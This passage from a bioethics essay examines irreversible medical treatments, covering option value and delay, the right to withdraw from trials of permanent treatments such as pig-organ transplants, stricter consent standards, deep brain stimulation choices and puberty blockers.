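Finally, stopping may be dangerous, as it is for some people who depend on a brain stimulator. In the original example, the patient suffered a harm of 1 before she stopped. If a withdrawal crisis raised the total harm to 12, she would do just as well to continue, and the option to stop would be worth nothing. Because dependence develops over time, that option may be worth a lot in the first month and nothing by the fifth year.

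### Waiting for better evidence

A patient cannot stop a permanent treatment, but she can often put off having it. Suppose that in two years researchers will be able to tell her whether she is one of the people it helps. She will then have the treatment if it helps her and refuse it if it doesn't. If her untreated condition is worth 0, waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6,$$

minus whatever she loses through the delay. Having the treatment now is worth 1.2, so she should wait unless two years' delay would cost her more than 4.8. If her untreated condition is worth −8, waiting is worth only 2.8 before she subtracts the cost of delay, and she should wait only if that cost is below 1.6. It will probably be higher, since she would spend the two years seriously ill.

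This calculation overstates the value of waiting, because trials usually show how many people a treatment helps and rarely show what will happen to a particular patient. If a treatment helps 60% of patients and harms 40%, and no test can predict who will be in which group, a patient who waits while researchers treat a thousand more people will still face the same odds. Waiting makes sense if the 0.6 reflects doubt about whether the treatment works at all, or if the trial might reveal who is at risk. According to the OECD, delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance.

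Somebody also has to produce the information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive with time, whatever the decision-maker did. This may be true of a forest, whose value scientists can study without cutting it down. In a first-in-human trial, however, researchers learn what the treatment does to people only by giving it to someone. A patient who waits benefits from the participants who did not, and if every patient waited, nobody would learn the treatment's effects on people. Option value can therefore be a reason for one patient to wait, but not for all of them to. It also gives researchers a reason to treat the first participants one at a time, so that each later participant can benefit from what happened to the earlier ones.

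The same trade-off arises when health authorities decide whether to make a new drug generally available. Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, reports that NICE, which makes such decisions in the United Kingdom, carried out 229 appraisals of new cancer drugs between 2011 and 2022. In 158 of them, fewer than half of the people in the trial had died, so nobody yet knew how long most of them would live. An authority can approve a drug while research continues, or it can wait for the results. Vervaart says waiting may be better when approval would be hard to reverse or would involve large unrecoverable costs. But patients who could have benefited from the drug lose some health in the meantime.

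*Putting the substance in substantial evidence* gives a hypothetical case in which two more years of research would save later patients about 435 years of good health by making a wrong decision less likely. The delay would take about 127 such years from patients, leaving a net gain of 308, so on those figures the authority should wait. However, many of the people harmed by the delay are ill now, and some of them will die before the authority decides.

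### When refusing is irreversible too

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) turns option value into a rule for governments, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this rule, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or how likely it is, they should "purchase" an option to prevent it later. Any precaution that keeps a choice open counts, even if it involves no spending. The rule is more precise than a general instruction to be careful because it gives a reason for the extra caution and limits what regulators should give up for the option to what it is worth.

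One objection is that every choice rules something out. Sunstein acknowledges that because time runs in one direction, all losses are irreversible in a sense. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get that afternoon back. If the principle applied to all such losses, it would apply to every option and couldn't help anyone choose between them.

Sunstein replies that environmentalists have large and lasting changes for the worse in mind. That is surely what they mean, but it again treats irreversibility as just seriousness. A better reply is that every choice is irreversible in some respect, but few take away an option that is worth much. The option's value is how much a person would expect to gain from being able to change the choice after learning more. The tennis player would gain almost nothing, since she can work tomorrow, while the patient in the original example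 would gain 4.4.

Precaution can also be irreversible, which is a more serious difficulty. In Sunstein's example of climate change, delay lets greenhouse gases build up, and some of them stay in the atmosphere for centuries. But a country that acts now spends money it can't recover on equipment, and it may turn to nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks. He concludes that we often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and that the right choice depends on how large and how likely the losses are under each option.

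In medicine, the irreversible loss from waiting is often the progress of the disease. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes his principle as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while people learn more. But a patient with a worsening disease cannot keep her condition stable by waiting. If she refuses an experimental treatment this year, she may be too ill to have it next year, and the disease may do permanent damage in the meantime. *Medical decision analysis for personalized oncology at the patient bedside* includes this risk in its model of "watchful waiting", the practice of monitoring a slow-growing cancer instead of treating it immediately. Waiting spares the patient the side effects of treatment, but the cancer may grow until treatment is no longer feasible.

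In *A Decision Rule for Determining the Optimal Transplant Listing Window*, Delaney (2021) proposed a rule for doctors to use when both acting and waiting can harm the patient. She studied patients born with only one working pumping chamber in the heart. Surgeons operate on them in childhood, but the repaired circulation eventually fails, and they may then need a transplant. A transplant is irreversible and can kill the patient, so doctors have a reason to wait and see how quickly the patient declines. But if they wait too long, the patient becomes too ill to survive the operation. Under Delaney's rule, doctors should put a patient on the waiting list when their condition lies between two thresholds, "too well" and "too unwell", and should do so earlier if the patient is declining quickly or is likely to wait a long time for a heart. She demonstrated the rule on hypothetical patients, and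 says that doctors would need real data to set its values before using it.

The example of the experimental treatment shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose that waiting would tell the seriously ill patient exactly what the permanent treatment would do to her, and that its only downside is the chance that she becomes too ill to have it. Waiting is worth 2.8 if she stays well enough, but if she doesn't, she is left with her untreated condition, which is worth −8. Having the treatment now is worth 1.2. She should therefore have it now if the chance of missing it is more than about 15%, even though it has a 40% chance of permanently harming her. The patient whose untreated condition is worth 0 should wait unless that chance is above 80%.

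## Leaving a trial that cannot be undone

Researchers must tell a patient in a trial that she may withdraw at any time without penalty, even if the treatment is permanent and she cannot stop it once she has had it. It is unclear what she then gains from this right, or whether she can validly consent to a treatment when she will have no way to take her consent back.

### How the right to withdraw grew

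The Nuremberg Code gave people in experiments only a limited right to leave. A person could end the experiment if he had reached a physical or mental state "where continuation of the experiment seems to him impossible". This did not cover someone who found the experiment tedious or had stopped trusting the researchers.

Later codes dropped the condition, as Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues (2014) recount in *The evolution of withdrawal*. The World Medical Association's declaration allows participants to withdraw "at any time without reprisal". The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) added in its 2002 guidelines that people who leave must not lose any benefits they would otherwise be entitled to.

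Some documents then extended the right to material that researchers had already collected. Under a 2003 UNESCO declaration on genetic data, researchers should handle a person's samples and data as she wishes once she withdraws her consent. CIOMS partly retreated from this in its 2009 guidelines for studies of disease in whole populations. Under those guidelines, researchers must stop collecting new data from anyone who withdraws, but they may keep what they already have if they made clear at the start that they would. Melham and colleagues, who study biobanks, suggest that the right may have begun to weaken. Biobanks store tissue and health data for many research projects, and the paper points out that nobody can recall data that other laboratories have merged into larger sets.

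### What a participant can end

A participant who says she wants to leave a trial may want to end further doses, follow-up visits and tests, the use of her data, or the treatment's effects on her body.

She can refuse further doses and end follow-up. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* (Denner, 2026) quotes US government guidance that requires researchers to stop drawing blood, taking tissue or otherwise gathering data from a participant who withdraws from every part of a study.

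A participant who withdraws has less control over her data. Researchers can agree not to use it in future, but they cannot remove it from results already published. LifeGene, a Swedish biobank, asks people who withdraw to choose between no further contact, no further access and no further use. Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, doubt that the reasons for letting people leave a trial also give them control over data and samples. Protecting someone's body does not mean protecting all information about it, and people do not regard the hair they leave on a barber's floor as part of themselves. A right to remove data would need its own justification, such as privacy or the fear of discrimination.

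Whether a trial participant can end the effects on her body depends on the treatment. After a one-time gene therapy, she cannot end them and has no more doses to refuse, so she can withdraw only from follow-up and future uses of her data.

Leaving a trial of a permanent treatment is riskier than leaving a trial of a daily pill. A participant who leaves a pill trial usually ends most of the danger along with the monitoring. If she leaves after a permanent treatment, only the monitoring ends, so a side effect that appears six years later may go unnoticed for longer than if she had stayed.

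### Whether valid consent must be revocable

One might think that a participant who cannot get out of a treatment never validly agreed to it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Consent to take part in research is valid only if the participant can revoke it.
2. A participant who has had an irreversible treatment can no longer revoke her consent to it.
3. Therefore nobody can validly consent to an irreversible treatment in research.

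If the argument is sound, ethics committees should reject every trial of a new operation as well as every trial of a one-time gene therapy.

Ordinary medicine has no such rule. A patient whose surgeon has removed her appendix cannot revoke her consent the next day, but nobody thinks this makes her consent invalid. The philosopher Eric Chwang, in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research* (2008), also mentions amputations and blood transfusions. He thinks irreversibility calls for greater certainty that the person wants to go ahead, but doesn't justify a ban.

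Living organ donors can validly consent to a permanent loss for someone else's sake. A woman who gives her brother a kidney can change her mind until the anaesthetic takes effect, but she cannot get the kidney back a year later. Her case counts against a reply that a defender of the argument could make, that research needs a stricter rule than surgery because surgery is for the patient's own good and research is largely for other people's. Surgeons do know the risks of donating a kidney far better than researchers know those of a first-in-human trial, but that difference concerns uncertainty rather than permanence.

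The argument seems persuasive because "revoke" is ambiguous. Revoking consent normally means withdrawing permission for what other people would otherwise do next. A participant in an irreversible trial can do this throughout. She can refuse the infusion before it starts and the blood tests that follow it. She can't withdraw permission for the infusion once it is over, but the same is true of any completed blood test. In this sense, irreversible treatments do not make consent less revocable.

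If "revoke" means undoing what has already happened, she cannot revoke her consent to an irreversible treatment. But on that definition the first premise is false. Surgeons cannot put back a biopsy, and researchers cannot remove a participant's answers from a published average, so the premise would invalidate consent to nearly all research, including trials of drugs that leave the body within a day.

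Permanence therefore does not invalidate consent, but a misleading account of withdrawal might. Melham and colleagues quote a template consent form for biobanks in which people declare themselves "free to withdraw at any time", with the details in a separate information sheet. A patient who read only that phrase before a one-time treatment could easily take it as a promise that she could undo her decision. The 2015 meta-analysis found that most participants know they are free to withdraw, but they may not know what withdrawing would achieve.

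Researchers should tell a prospective participant plainly that nobody can remove the treatment once she has had it. They should explain which visits she may refuse, what they can and cannot do about her data, and what protection she would lose by giving up her check-ups. If they let her believe that withdrawing from the trial would end the treatment's effects, they have misled her about something that could easily decide whether she takes part.

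### Why participants may leave without penalty

People often commit themselves to future actions, so treating research differently needs a justification. Robert Levine, a writer on research ethics, suggested that participants volunteer for the good of others and therefore owe the researchers nothing. Schaefer and Wertheimer reply that volunteers can acquire obligations as they take part. For example, someone who agrees to help a friend move a heavy bureau should not let go halfway down the stairs, even though they were free to refuse at the start.

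Another explanation is that consent to research, like consent to sex, must continue throughout. Schaefer and Wertheimer contrast this with a furniture maker's agreement to deliver 500 beds to a new hotel by 1 June or pay a penalty. If every agreement required continuing consent, the hotel could not hold the furniture maker to the penalty, and contracts would be nearly useless. Anyone who gives this explanation therefore has to explain why consent to research is more like consent to sex than like an agreement to deliver beds.

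They offer five reasons of their own. Researchers know far more about the trial than participants ever will. Even a careful participant cannot tell beforehand how burdensome it will be for her. Researchers can recruit extra people in case some leave, while a participant has no way to spread her risk across many trials. Society gives people's bodies more protection than their property. The freedom to leave also helps the public trust research. The closest comparison they give is a US law that lets customers cancel a purchase from a door-to-door salesman within three days. The salesman may not offer a discount to a customer who gives up this right.

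These reasons are at least as strong when the treatment is permanent, but the right to withdraw helps less. It is meant to protect someone who finds the trial worse than she expected, and after a one-time treatment she finds out too late. Researchers could still give her something like the customer's three days by requiring a wait between signing the form and having the treatment, when she can still refuse it.

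### Whether participants can give up the right

Chwang thinks participants can sometimes promise not to leave a trial. He imagines a safe but extremely expensive drug that raises blood oxygen. Participants take it and wear a clip on one finger for five minutes. The researcher can afford so few doses that the study will fail if anyone takes the clip off early, so she will run it only if everyone promises to keep it on. Chwang sees nothing wrong with such a promise. He argues that forbidding it would restrict people's autonomy in the name of protecting it, and would stop a study that everyone involved wants.

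Chwang considers the objection that a participant who gives up the right to withdraw can never get it back. He answers that people also make irreversible contracts, and that researchers should be surer that the participant means it. Another objection is that giving up the right resembles selling oneself into slavery, which Mill thought nobody should be free to do. Chwang replies that a participant gives up only a few freedoms for a limited time. He allows that the right might be impossible to waive in a study that lasted for life and severely restricted what participants could do.

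In 2005 the ethicist Sarah Edwards defended the more modest position that participants may agree to a penalty for leaving. Terrance McConnell disagreed in his 2010 article *The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*.

Schaefer and Wertheimer ask whether institutions should recognise a waiver of the right to withdraw, whereas Chwang asks whether a particular participant would do anything wrong by waiving her right. A worker might reasonably accept less than the minimum wage, but if the law let workers waive it, employers could require everyone to do so. Researchers could likewise make a waiver a condition of joining a trial, since participants usually cannot negotiate the terms.

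Chwang thinks participants are in a stronger position than workers, because researchers struggle to recruit enough of them and most could live comfortably without joining a trial. In a footnote he makes an exception for patients whose last hope of treatment is a trial. This exception is large when the treatment is drastic and permanent, because researchers often offer such treatments to these patients.

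Schaefer and Wertheimer still leave open whether the rules should let participants waive the right to withdraw in some trials. They imagine a trial in which participants fill in questionnaires one, six and twelve months after their last treatment, and in which the results are worthless without the answers. Participants might pay a deposit and get it back when they finish. Filling in a form is neither dangerous nor physically intrusive, so most of the reasons for the right have little force. Follow-up after a permanent treatment can resemble this example if it consists of an annual questionnaire, but regular blood tests or biopsies would raise the concern about bodily intrusion again.

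### Pig organs and the risk to other people

In the cases so far, only the researchers have had a reason to stop a participant from leaving. In xenotransplantation, the transplantation of animal cells, tissues or organs into people, the public may also have a reason, because a virus from the animal could infect the recipient and then spread to others. The drugs that keep her immune system from rejecting the transplant also make it harder for her to fight an infection. Many researchers therefore want to monitor recipients for life.

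The danger to other people is still hypothetical. All pigs carry retroviruses in their DNA, and some can infect human cells in the laboratory. But *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation* (Hawthorne, Wolf et al., 2026) reports that no recipient in any trial of pig tissue has been infected with one. The first patient to receive a pig heart received a pig herpesvirus with it, which contributed to his death. Denner blames the transmission on an unsuitable screening test, and notes that this virus does not infect human cells. An unknown virus might, however, and the recipient could pass it on before anyone noticed.

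In 2007 the physicians Monique Spillman and Robert Sade argued in *Clinical Trials of Xenotransplantation* that researchers should require participants to waive the right to withdraw. They reasoned that lifelong surveillance after the transplant already takes that right away in practice, so it is more honest to say so beforehand. Supporters call the waiver a Ulysses contract. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them not to release him until the ship is past, however much he begs. In *Clinical Trials of Xenotransplantation and Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), Spillman and Sade also discuss such contracts for permanently implanted technology.

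Psychiatrists already use a version of the Ulysses contract, in which a patient who expects to relapse can authorise doctors in advance to override her refusal of treatment while she is ill. Denner objects that a pig kidney does not impair its recipient's judgment in this way. Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would destroy his judgment, but a recipient who refuses a blood test in the sixth year may be thinking as clearly as she did when she signed. This seems right, so the waiver has to be justified as a way to protect other people from her, not to protect her from her own bad judgment.

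A contract may be a poor way to protect the public from infection. Chwang observes that it is usually easier to collect a fine from someone than to make them turn up for a blood test. A fine could compensate researchers for missing data, but it would not detect an infection. That would require testing the recipient against her will. Public health law might justify this if there were good evidence that she was carrying a dangerous virus, whether or not she had signed a waiver. Without such evidence, forced testing would be hard to justify even with her signature. Schaefer and Wertheimer treat danger to others as a possible exception to the right to withdraw, and that exception would not depend on a waiver either.

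Bobier, Rodger and colleagues (2024) reach a more drastic conclusion in *Xenograft recipients and the right to withdraw from a clinical trial*. They think the trials may not be justifiable if they require a waiver, because of the ethical and legal obstacles to one. Denner rejects the dilemma. He argues that no recipient can realistically abandon medical care, because anyone with a transplant needs anti-rejection drugs and check-ups for life. In his view, a recipient who did would lose the organ and die, and would then no longer be a danger to anyone.

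Denner's argument works better for hearts than for kidneys. A woman who received a pig kidney at NYU Langone Health in New York in November 2024 had it removed the following April, after an unrelated infection led to complications and the kidney stopped working properly. She went back to dialysis. A kidney recipient can therefore survive without the organ, but there may still be reason to monitor her after it is removed, according to *Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates*. She might also keep seeing her doctors for ordinary care while refusing tests for pig viruses.

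### What recent trials ask of participants

In United Therapeutics' EXPAND trial (*Study to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy of the 10 GE Xenokidney*), surgeons transplant kidneys from pigs with ten edited genes into people whose kidneys have failed. The participants either do not qualify for a human kidney or are unlikely to get one in time. According to NYU Langone Health's *First Gene-Edited Pig Kidney Transplant Clinical Trial Begins*, researchers study each participant for 24 weeks, then monitor the kidney's function and check for animal infections for the rest of the participant's life. They exclude anyone whose history of not following medical advice suggests that they might not comply. This exclusion would be unnecessary if every recipient could be relied on to stay in care, as Denner supposes.

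A second trial uses a pig kidney combined with tissue from the thymus, an organ of the immune system. According to TrialX, a website that lists trials, follow-up lasts for the participant's lifetime or, if surgeons remove the kidney, until 52 weeks after the removal. Participants can therefore end the monitoring only by losing the kidney.

Surveillance can involve more than tests. *What does it take to consent to islet cell xenotransplantation?* summarises a consent form that the International Xenotransplantation Association proposed. The form covers possible quarantine, a duty to educate partners and family, and agreement to an autopsy. US guidance also advises recipients not to donate blood. Northwestern University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Review Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that hospital staff at its EXPAND site who directly touch the pig kidney must consent to join a surveillance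 programme, while joining is optional for other staff.

Hawthorne and colleagues, writing for the same association, call long-term monitoring a "non-negotiable" condition of taking part. They do not think researchers should also require consent from a participant's partner or household, because that would let other people veto her decision. But a participant who accepts monitoring as a condition of joining does not necessarily give up her right to withdraw from it. Under the FDA's guidance, as Denner quotes it, researchers should explain the planned lifelong surveillance on the consent form. A participant can sincerely agree to this and still change her mind ten years later. In 2025 The Hastings Center, a US bioethics institute, reported that specialists still disagreed about whether to require participants to agree to long-term monitoring.

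*Clinical and ethical considerations for pediatric cardiac xenotransplantation candidates* recommends that trial plans treat leaving the research separately from ongoing medical and public health duties. A recipient could then refuse research biopsies and further use of her data but still have a yearly test for pig viruses. This would satisfy many people who want to leave, and would limit the conflict to those who also refuse the test. The conflict would be hardest to resolve for someone who received a pig heart as a child, because her parents would have agreed to the monitoring on her behalf. As an adult, she could fairly object that she had never promised anything.

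## Whether irreversible choices need stronger consent

A person can validly consent to a permanent treatment, but perhaps her consent has to meet a higher standard than for a treatment she can stop. Suppose a tired patient signs a form after a short talk with a doctor, having understood most of what she heard. That may be enough for a cream that washes off. Most people would want stronger consent before a surgeon destroyed part of her brain, even if she seemed equally sure about both treatments.

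### Feinberg's sliding scale

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that the state may stop adults from taking risks with their own lives only when their choice is not voluntary enough, or when officials need time to find out whether it is. A choice can fall short because the person is under pressure from others, drunk, ill, acting on impulse or wrong about the facts. Few choices are free of every such defect, so Feinberg did not demand perfect voluntariness. Instead, he offered rules of thumb by which a choice must be more voluntary the riskier the conduct is and the more irrevocable the harm the person risks.

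The rule about irrevocable harm is justified separately from the size of the harm, because a patient who consents by mistake can correct the mistake later only if she can stop the treatment. Without this reason, the rule might seem to count permanence twice, as the committee member did, since Feinberg already requires stronger consent for greater harms.

Suppose one patient in ten who signs the form has misunderstood something important, and the treatment harms her in a way she would never have accepted. As in the earlier example, the harm is 12 points if it is permanent and 1 point if she can stop the treatment. The average loss per patient from these mistakes is then 1.2 points when the treatment is permanent and 0.1 when it is not. Now suppose a second interview would catch every mistake, but the delay and worry would harm each patient by half a point. The interview would be worthwhile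 only before the permanent treatment. It would remain worthwhile there as long as it caught at least 42% of the mistakes.

### Mill, Dworkin and the choice to stop choosing

On Feinberg's scale, a patient may take any risk with her own body if her choice is voluntary enough. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill also argued that society should not interfere with competent adults for their own good, but he would not let a man sell himself into slavery. Mill reasoned that we respect a man's choices out of respect for his liberty, and that by selling himself he gives up all later use of it.

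In his 1972 essay "Paternalism", the philosopher Gerald Dworkin drew a narrow principle from Mill's example, that we may restrict someone's freedom for his own good to preserve a wider range of freedom for him. Dworkin also suggested that sensible people, knowing how weak-willed and ill-informed they can be, would agree in advance to some limits on their dangerous and irreversible decisions. He compared such limits to an insurance policy. But he put the burden of proof on officials and wanted them to use the least restrictive means available.

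Unlike Mill, Feinberg would explain the ban on slavery contracts by saying that officials could hardly ever be sure a man had sold himself voluntarily enough, given what he stood to lose. On this view the ban guards against mistakes about consent, whereas Mill would object to the contract even if the man's consent were fully voluntary.

Few medical treatments take away a person's future choices as slavery does. An amputation is permanent, but the patient can still decide where to live, whom to marry and whether to have another operation. If a disease is destroying a patient's mind, refusing a treatment may leave her with fewer choices than accepting it. Mill's exception would apply most clearly to a treatment that permanently removed a patient's capacity to make decisions. For other permanent treatments, Feinberg's scale and Dworkin's insurance policy both support precautions rather than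 a ban.

### Patients who cannot reach a higher bar

Doctors usually offer drastic experimental treatments to very ill patients. These patients may have the most to gain, but their illness can also make it harder for them to choose well. If an ethics committee sets a stricter standard for consent, it may exclude the people the trial was meant to help.

Some candidates for deep brain stimulation (DBS) have conditions that may affect how they judge its risks and benefits. *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation* (Mandarelli, Moretti and colleagues, 2018) reports that almost a quarter of people with Parkinson's disease have mild cognitive impairment when they are diagnosed, and about a fifth have major depression. Depression can make patients too pessimistic about an operation. People with obsessive compulsive disorder tend to be unusually averse to risk, so they may overestimate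 the danger of a useful treatment and turn it down.

These last two examples point to a flaw in how people usually apply the scale. Doctors may question whether a depressed patient who accepts an operation chose voluntarily enough, but they will probably take her at her word if she refuses, even though the same illness may have led her to refuse. Refusing can also be irreversible, as it is for a patient who will soon be too ill to have the treatment. A strict standard for acceptance then protects her from wrongly accepting but not from wrongly refusing. Doctors cannot fix this by applying the same standard to refusals, because nobody should be put into a trial against her will. They can at least ask a patient who refuses whether she understands what she is giving up, and offer to ask her again when her mood has improved.

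Defenders of the scale can also reply that a higher standard doesn't have to exclude anyone if researchers help patients meet it. Researchers can do this in at least three ways, each of which addresses a different defect in the patient's choice.

A waiting period guards against impulsive decisions and gives a patient time to recover from bad news or a persuasive doctor. It doesn't help someone who still misunderstands the trial when the wait ends. Delay is also more harmful when a disease is moving fast, so a fixed period that suits a patient with a stable tremor could harm one with an aggressive cancer.

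Tests of understanding address ignorance. Mandarelli and colleagues divide the capacity to consent into four abilities: understanding the information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning about the alternatives, and expressing a clear choice. Appreciation is separate from understanding because a patient may be able to recite that a trial is experimental and still not believe that it could fail in her own case. Doctors can measure all four abilities with structured interviews, such as the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool. If researchers explain again whatever a patient got wrong and then retest her, the test helps her to consent instead of merely screening her out. A diagnosis is not a reliable way to judge whether someone can consent. In one small trial of DBS for people with Parkinson's dementia, researchers judged all six participants capable of consenting. But Mandarelli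 and colleagues found no studies that had measured the decision-making capacity of patients receiving DBS for dystonia, essential tremor or Tourette syndrome, so it is unclear how many of them would struggle.

Independent advice helps protect patients from pressure and false hope. An adviser with no stake in the trial can tell a patient that the researchers need participants, that her own doctor will keep treating her if she refuses, and that the trial may not help her. But an adviser must know the treatment well to be useful, and in a new field the people who know it best often work on the trial.

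These measures can greatly improve a choice, but the patient cannot learn from them what life will be like after the treatment.

### Choosing to become someone else

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences are transformative. Such an experience is so new to a person that they cannot know beforehand what it will be like, and it deeply changes them, including what they care about. Paul's best-known example from ordinary life is having a first child. Pugh thinks any treatment that greatly relieves an otherwise untreatable disorder could plausibly be transformative too.

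The change can also come from the treatment's success. Some people who have been ill for most of their lives struggle after a treatment works, because the illness had shaped their relationships, their plans and what others expected of them. Doctors call this the burden of normality. A patient can know all the clinical facts about her recovery and still not know how she will live without the disease.

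According to Pugh, transformative experiences cause two problems for consent. First, if an autonomous choice requires substantial understanding, a patient who cannot know what the result will be like may not understand enough. Second, if the treatment changes her values, it is unclear which values should guide the choice. The second problem is especially hard in psychiatry, where changing a patient's outlook may be the purpose of the treatment.

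The problem of understanding is less serious than it looks, because people validly consent to have children, emigrate and join the army without knowing what any of these will feel like. Consent requires a patient to understand the facts that matter to her choice, and one of those facts may be that she cannot imagine the outcome. If the treatment is established, she can also talk to former patients. If eighteen out of twenty are glad they had it, she has learned something useful even if she cannot picture their lives. The first participants in a trial have nobody to ask, so uncertainty makes it harder for them to consent to a transformative treatment than it will be for later patients.

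Changed values are a deeper problem, because they also affect what former patients say. For example, a novelist whose severe anxiety drives her to write might be offered an experimental treatment that would leave her calm but might end all her interest in her books. She dreads that now, but afterwards she would probably be content. Former patients will tell her they are glad they had the treatment, but it may have made them glad about whatever it did to them. Their contentment is some evidence that their lives are going well, but weaker evidence that the novelist, given her current values, has reason to have the treatment.

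Paul suggests that people facing such choices can ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. That may suit someone deciding whether to have a child, but it seems a weak basis for agreeing to a permanent experiment on one's brain, particularly for a patient who wants her hands to stop shaking and has no wish to become someone else.

### Trying a treatment before committing to it

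Pugh argues that a patient can try a treatment if someone can switch it off. With deep brain stimulation, she can experience the new state before deciding whether to stay in it, whereas a lesion commits her to that state before she knows what it is like.

He gives two other reasons why a treatment with full-blooded reversibility serves a patient's autonomy. First, she can keep making choices throughout the treatment, whereas with a lesion she chooses only once. He thinks this matters especially when the disorder involves a feeling of having no control. Second, she can act on preferences that depend on how the treatment turns out. A patient may reasonably accept a one-in-twenty risk of slurred speech, even if she would have refused had she known it would happen to her. If she can switch the treatment off, she gets what she would have chosen with full knowledge.

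In 2004, the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues described a Parkinson's patient who became manic when current was sent into his subthalamic nucleus, a small region deep in the brain. He had been competent before the treatment, but afterwards he was competent only with the current off. His doctors therefore had to discuss his future with him when his symptoms were at their worst. He chose to keep the stimulation on, which let him move but left him manic and in a psychiatric ward, rather than live in a nursing home with a clear mind.

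Pugh stresses that the patient had already experienced both lives. This is an advantage, but the patient was judging the mania from memory, and people may remember a manic episode as more enjoyable or more shameful than it was.

The case also comes close to Mill's exception. The patient gave up his capacity to decide about his treatment by turning the current on, including whether to turn it off again. Unlike the slave, he could get that capacity back, but only if somebody else turned the current off. Reversibility therefore protected him from his own decision only as long as his doctors were willing to turn it off and ask him again. They could agree with him on dates for doing this while the current was off, but he might refuse, because each date would bring back the symptoms he was trying to escape.

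Pugh's answer works best for changes that happen quickly. A patient learns within hours or days whether the stimulation makes her manic, but she may need years to learn how she copes with being well, and by then she may no longer be able to stop the stimulation safely. She must also have brain surgery before she can try it. Pugh's answer does not help someone considering a one-time gene therapy, who must still choose in advance.

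### Which state should decide

Trying a treatment settles the matter easily if the patient gives the same answer with and without it. Meier and D'Sa consider what doctors should do when the answers differ. They distinguish two ways stimulation can affect a decision. It may give a patient the capacity to decide or take that capacity away, as it did for the man with mania. Or it may leave her competent in both states but change her choice.

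Their example of the latter is an imaginary patient called Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and then develops bowel cancer. Surgeons offer her two operations. The simpler one gives her a stoma, an opening in the abdomen for waste, which would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place. In the harder one, they would try to remove the cancer. Ruth's stimulator helps her movement but lowers her mood. She understands both operations equally well whether it is on or off. When it is on, she thinks the harder one is too risky and chooses the stoma, but when it is off, she feels more confident and prefers to have the cancer out.

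Meier and D'Sa propose five ways to handle such a disagreement. The table applies them to Ruth, assuming she usually has the device on and the surgeons first saw her with it on.

| What doctors could do | What Ruth would get | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the choice she makes in her usual state | The stoma | Her usual settings may change after the operation |
| Follow her latest choice | The attempt to remove the cancer | She may have spent very little time in that state |
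| Follow her earliest choice | The stoma | She had the least time to learn and reflect, and the law gives priority to a competent patient's latest decision |
| Record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other | Whatever she decides after hearing both | She is always either on or off, so she never has a neutral view |
| Change the options until she picks the same one in both states | A new plan, if the surgeons can find one | There may be no such plan, or too little real choice left |

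They do not say which is best in general, because that depends on what makes a preference authentic, and philosophers disagree about that. A stimulator that someone has had for years can become part of who she is, and some patients may be most themselves with it on. Switching off Ruth's stimulator would also not leave her free from outside influences, because her disease can affect her mood and thinking too.

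Some disagreements are easier to settle than Ruth's. When a patient has capacity in only one state, what she decides in that state should count, even if she spends most of her life in the other. This is why it was right to ask the manic patient while the device was off. It also matters whether a patient prefers the state she is in when asked. If the novelist could switch her treatment on and off, she might want to stay calm whenever she was calm, and want her anxiety back whenever she was anxious. She would then have learned a good deal from trying the treatment, but not what to do. The man with Parkinson's chose the state he was not in, which makes it less likely that his preference was simply a product of his state at the time.

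When Ruth's two decisions conflict and both are competent, her doctors could favour the option that lets her change her mind later. If her surgeons could form the stoma now and safely attempt to remove the cancer in a month, she would have time to consider her reasons from both states. Feinberg's scale supports this extra care, since a choice that changes with a switch is less settled than it appeared, and she may soon lose one of her options. But if the cancer could become inoperable within the month, the stoma may be the irreversible choice, and looking for a reversible one will not help.

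Doctors can offer such a check but cannot impose it. Meier and D'Sa hold that a competent patient may refuse to change her settings and still decide about her treatment. They also warn against using the check routinely when the stimulator treats a psychiatric disorder, because switching it off could cause extreme distress or endanger the patient or others.

### Children and their adult selves

A child who makes a lasting choice cannot consult the adult who will live with it, whereas an adult who tries a treatment can compare herself with and without it within a week. In a 1980 essay, Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that parents and others should keep certain choices open until the child is old enough to make them. This principle is easy to apply when waiting keeps the choices open, but it gives much less guidance when the child's body is changing during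 the wait.

Puberty blockers are a difficult case of this kind. They suppress the hormones of puberty, which delays changes such as a deeper voice or breast growth. Some doctors have given them to children with gender incongruence, a lasting mismatch between the gender a child experiences and the sex registered at birth. Supporters have often described the treatment as a pause that can end when the child stops taking the drugs. For a child who will go on to live as another gender, puberty itself brings changes that are hard or impossible to reverse.

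Critics dispute that the pause is harmless or fully reversible. Genspect NZ, a New Zealand campaign group, argues that puberty blockers may have lasting consequences because they prevent puberty from happening at the normal time, and that their long-term effects are highly uncertain. The journalist Benjamin Ryan notes in *Britain's Study of Puberty Blockers Will Mostly Be a Pointless Waste* that in several studies, almost all the young people who took blockers for gender dysphoria, the distress that a mismatch between gender identity and sex can cause, went on to masculinising or feminising hormones. He doubts that clinics could have identified the right children so accurately, and concludes that young people do not use the drugs as time to think.

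The two sides are partly talking about different things. The drug's effect on hormones is temporary and controllable, because a child can stop taking it. That does not show that her bones, brain and fertility will be as they would have been if puberty had come on time. She also cannot go back and have puberty at the same age as her friends. Ryan's evidence does not settle the matter either, since nearly everyone might continue because the drug makes it harder to turn back, or because the children who asked for it would have wanted to continue anyway. Genspect NZ itself accepts that the studies do not prove that blockers cause young people to go on to hormones.

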